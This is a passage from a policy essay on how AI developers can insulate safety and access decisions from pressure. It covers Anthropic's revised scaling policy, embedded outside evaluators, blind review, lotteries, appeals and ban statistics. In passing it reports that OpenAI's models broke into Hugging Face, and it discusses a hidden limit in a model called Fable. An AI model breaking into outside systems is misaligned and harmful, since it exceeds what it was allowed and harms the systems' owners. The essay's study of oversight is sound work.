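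The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests did not prove that they were dangerous either. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Anthropic also said that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

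Competition mattered too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A rule designed to resist petitions would not have stopped this change, because the pressure came from rivals.

According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word. Some of them now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises. GovAI's researchers were also negative at first but became more favourable. They pointed out that the old policy let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival without equivalent protections was about to reach the same abilities. The pause had never been unconditional, though Anthropic had let people think it was. The researchers preferred an honest, weaker policy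 to a promise the company would not keep, but they worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting that came with them.

GovAI is right that a promise protects nobody if it isn't kept. But its argument supports much of the critics' point, since a company that withdraws a promise when it becomes hard to keep has shown that the promise could not withstand pressure.

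Safety frameworks that companies can change easily can become stricter as well as looser. OpenAI tightened its rules in August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, though it said the break-in was not the only reason. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reports that the company was rewriting its safety framework and applying tougher safeguards during training. It had also paused one kind of training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run.

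A company could keep that flexibility but make its rules harder to loosen. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it can relax a rule without advance notice. It could instead give 90 days' notice before relaxing a rule, and keep the old rule for models already in testing. Stricter rules could apply immediately. Under this proposal, Anthropic would probably have had to meet the original security standard for Claude Opus 4 or delay the model.

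### Who decides

Developers could separate the people who review applications from sales and publicity staff. Those staff could supply facts, such as how much computing capacity is free, but would have no vote and would not see draft decisions. Reviewers would then have less reason to think about a lost contract or a bad headline. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a rule for its access programmes.

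Managers can also undo a separation inside their own company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained. Anthropic lets employees report possible violations of its safety policy anonymously. They can choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. These measures help only if somebody notices a violation and trusts that promise.

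An outside committee could be more independent, like the medical committee that advised Johnson & Johnson or the research board at CERN. It could recommend decisions on individual applications, or make them itself if the developer agreed to be bound. AI companies have shared decisions with outsiders before, though these were about releasing whole models rather than giving individuals access. In 2023 OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which had to approve either company's release of any model above a certain capability level. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. But Microsoft was OpenAI's business partner and wanted to sell products built on the same models, so it was a poor check on commercial pressure. Members of an access committee should have no financial stake in its decisions.

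A developer could split the review of applications between two teams so that those deciding on access don't see applicants' names. The first team would check the applicant's identity, record and computer security. The second would get only the verified facts, such as "has published three papers on this disease", and decide whether the project justified access. Famous applicants would lose most of their advantage. The safeguard would fail when the facts identified the person, for instance if the request concerned a child with an extremely rare disease who had been on television that week.

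A lottery would suit a developer with more qualified applicants than places. With 200 applicants for 50 places, each would have a one in four chance, and knowing an employee would not help. Somebody who entered under four identities would raise their chance to about 68% (1 − 0.75^4), so the developer would need to check identities before the draw. It would also need a separate route for emergencies. A lottery makes no sense when the model is too dangerous for the applicants to use, because choosing them at random does not reduce the danger.

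### Boards and outside evaluators

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve some of the company's risk reports. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of any risk report. It approves the choice of reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. Without such a demand, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a model can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public report leaves out information that matters for judging the risk.

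Anthropic has also invited reviews that its policy did not require. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It also explained the differences, so readers could see how those changes affected its opinion. The review was thorough, but it covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the time it came out on 8 May, Anthropic's partners had been using the much stronger Mythos Preview for a month.

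Evaluators who work inside the company could be faster. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring in evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describe the results.

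| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks at first |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, apart from fixed exceptions | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, and others once OpenAI knows | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | No public results about models that only OpenAI uses |

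The six METR staff have Anthropic computers and office space but cannot see customer data, confidential legal advice or details of the models' architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels still need Anthropic's approval to publish. To prevent leaks, METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

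Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a regulator chooses the examiners and can punish the bank, whereas Anthropic chose METR. METR has some financial independence. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

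OpenAI's programme is more limited. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and Goodfire, the fourth assessor, will mostly give its findings to OpenAI's researchers.

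None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out. This is the most serious gap for resisting pressure. An evaluator with that task could tell the public whether OpenAI had released a model before meeting its own conditions, or withheld one for a reason its evidence did not support.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. But OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately. All three had been closely involved with an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now be less willing to talk to assessors.

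Too little time can also weaken an evaluation. The outside researchers who investigated the break-in initially had two days at OpenAI and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the admission about the AI agents came from the researchers' own report.

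These programmes are partly a result of pressure. OpenAI said only that the assessments supported its commitments under an accord with the White House. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* goes further, describing OpenAI as admitting that politics forced it to act. Still, the incidents and the political attention probably made the companies move faster than they otherwise would have.

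### Between yes and no

A developer that can only open an account or refuse one will find a sympathetic request hard to handle. It has more room to resist a demand for full access if it can offer something smaller. Companies already use some limited forms of access, but mostly for organisations and evaluators:

- Time limits are in use for OpenAI's assessors. An individual applicant could get an account that expired after 30 days, so that the company would have to make a new decision to continue. This fails if renewal becomes automatic.
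- Monitoring is in use at Anthropic, which keeps Mythos traffic for safety checks. It may detect a dangerous request only after the model has answered.
- Supervised sessions are close to what METR's team has at Anthropic, where it works with the company's equipment. Applicants could similarly visit an office or share a screen with an employee. The supervisor would need to understand the subject well enough to recognise a harmful request.
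- Staff can run the model and hand over only the results. OpenAI did something similar when it tried its unreleased model on thousands of mathematics problems, but it chose the problems. Letting outsiders submit their own is a proposal.

The last option could give mathematicians much of what they want without releasing the model. But they would have to show unfinished ideas to a company working on the same kinds of problems, and OpenAI began its work on Navier–Stokes after hearing a rumour about other people's research. The company would have to keep submissions away from its own research teams and promise not to compete with applicants. Staff time would also limit how many requests it could accept.

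### Reasons, appeals and public counts

People have less need to campaign when they can find out why a company refused them and ask somebody else to look again. No AI Lockout, a student-led campaign, wants this for people whose accounts AI companies have banned. These people have lost access to generally released models, but applicants for restricted ones face similar problems. The campaign asks for five things:

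1. clear reasons for bans
2. real review by a human
3. warnings when appropriate
4. a way to view and export data after a ban
5. a meaningful path back

The campaign began after Anthropic banned the father of Amy, one of the campaign's members, who was paying for Claude Max, one of the company's more expensive plans. According to the campaign, the notice mentioned suspicious signals and the usage policy but did not identify what he had done. He appealed and sent several follow-up emails over three or four weeks. The final reply upheld the ban without naming the rule he had broken, and he could not retrieve his old conversations. This is the family's account, and outsiders cannot tell whether the ban was justified. Even if it was, he could not have learned from the reply what to correct.

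Anthropic publishes figures on bans. The campaign cites 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful ones, a success rate of about 3.3%. The low rate could mean that nearly all the bans were correct, or that reviewers rarely looked closely. An independent reviewer could find out by re-examining a random sample of failed appeals. If 25 out of 500 were wrongly rejected, for example, then about 2,500 of the roughly 50,000 failed appeals probably were too.

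Human review seems affordable. At 20 minutes each, 52,000 appeals would take about 17,300 hours, or roughly 19 people working full time for six months. Difficult cases would take longer, and more people might appeal if they expected a real answer. A company can tell people which rule they broke without revealing how it detected the violation, so giving clear reasons need not help criminals. It can also usually return people's own files, though it might have to withhold dangerous material the model produced.

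The campaign acknowledges that public posts can sometimes make a company reconsider a case, and argues that "a fair appeal should not depend on having an audience." Rejected applicants for restricted models can reapply, but a proper appeal would go to someone who did not make the first decision and can reverse it. The appeal fails if the second reviewer only checks that the first completed the paperwork correctly.

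Companies could also publish how many individuals and how many organisations applied for restricted models, how many of each got access and how long each group waited. They should also publish the number of exceptions they granted. If a company approved 2% of ordinary individual applications but half of those forwarded by an executive, outsiders would have good reason to suspect favouritism. A company with a small programme could give ranges instead of exact numbers to avoid identifying anyone.

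### One request from start to finish

Suppose that a retired chemist has a daughter with an undiagnosed muscle disease. He posts a video asking a developer for its restricted biology model. Three million people watch it, and 80,000 sign a petition. No AI company is known to use the whole of the following procedure, but it combines the safeguards above:

1. On the first day, the publicity team sends the father the ordinary application form and tells journalists that the company does not discuss individual applications. The chief executive's office does the same with emails from his supporters.
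2. The next day, an intake officer marks his form urgent because a hospital geneticist has confirmed that the girl is getting worse. Anyone with similar medical evidence gets the same priority.
3. By day 3, a security team has verified the father and the geneticist. It finds that the father's home computer is too poorly protected for an account.
4. On day 4, two scientists who do not work with sales or publicity staff receive a file without names, the video or the petition. The applicants want to rank 40 genetic variants and then study how one of them changes a protein. Company staff try both tasks on the public model, which does the first well but blocks the second.
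5. On day 6, the reviewers refuse an account but approve 30 days of sessions in which a company scientist will run the second task with the geneticist present. A safety specialist will check the results before the company hands them over.
6. On day 7, the father receives the decision and the reasons in writing. He learns that the hospital could apply for an account on its own secure computers, and that he has 14 days to appeal.
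7. He appeals, and a new reviewer takes the case. The petition has grown to 200,000 signatures, but the file does not mention it. It does include a new laboratory result that points to a different protein and means the work will take longer. The reviewer extends the sessions to 60 days.
8. By day 30, the company has published a summary of the decision with the family's permission. It adds the case to its public counts and offers the same kind of session to other patients whose doctors can meet the conditions.

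The father gets help, though not the account he asked for, and the next family can get help without a video. Reviewers might still recognise the case from the news. If hundreds of families qualified, the company might not have enough scientists to run the sessions, and would then have to rank cases by medical urgency and perhaps draw lots among similar ones. An executive could also overrule the reviewers. The company could discourage this by requiring a written explanation for each such decision and publishing how often it happened.

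### Keeping justified criticism in

Insulating developers from pressure has a serious drawback, because the public is sometimes right. Anthropic stopped hiding Fable's limit on AI research because critics objected loudly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that in October 2026, after safety advocates complained that a draft AI law written by Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop, the company agreed to revise it. A company that routinely ignored angry critics might have dismissed both complaints.

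The procedure should therefore show reviewers what complaints contain but not how many there were. Intake staff could record each distinct argument or piece of evidence once, however many people repeated it, and send it to the reviewers. Ten thousand copies of the same letter would count as one argument, and might matter less than a single email showing that a safeguard blocked harmless cancer research. Reviewers would have to answer each substantial point in writing, so that they could not quietly discard the inconvenient ones.

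The number of people affected does matter for some decisions. Retiring a model that a million people need is worse than retiring one that a hundred need. But a petition is a poor measure of need because it leaves out people who didn't hear about the campaign. The company could instead survey a random sample of its customers, including people who had no easy way to choose the model. Similarly, if somebody shows that a classifier is blocking harmless questions, the company could examine a random sample of 1,000 blocked requests. If 300 were harmless, it would have a strong reason to change the classifier, however many people had complained.

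Developers should also send criticism of a rule to a group that doesn't judge applications, so that it leads to a better rule rather than a single exception. This group could consider new evidence about the rules every three months, or within days if someone might be in danger, and the company could publish the answer. Any change should help people the company has already refused as well.

Outsiders often lack the evidence such a procedure would require because they can't test the model without access to it. Critics could object to Fable's hidden limit only because Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card. A company that demands evidence from its critics has to publish enough about its tests and decisions for them to find some, and let evaluators look for the rest.
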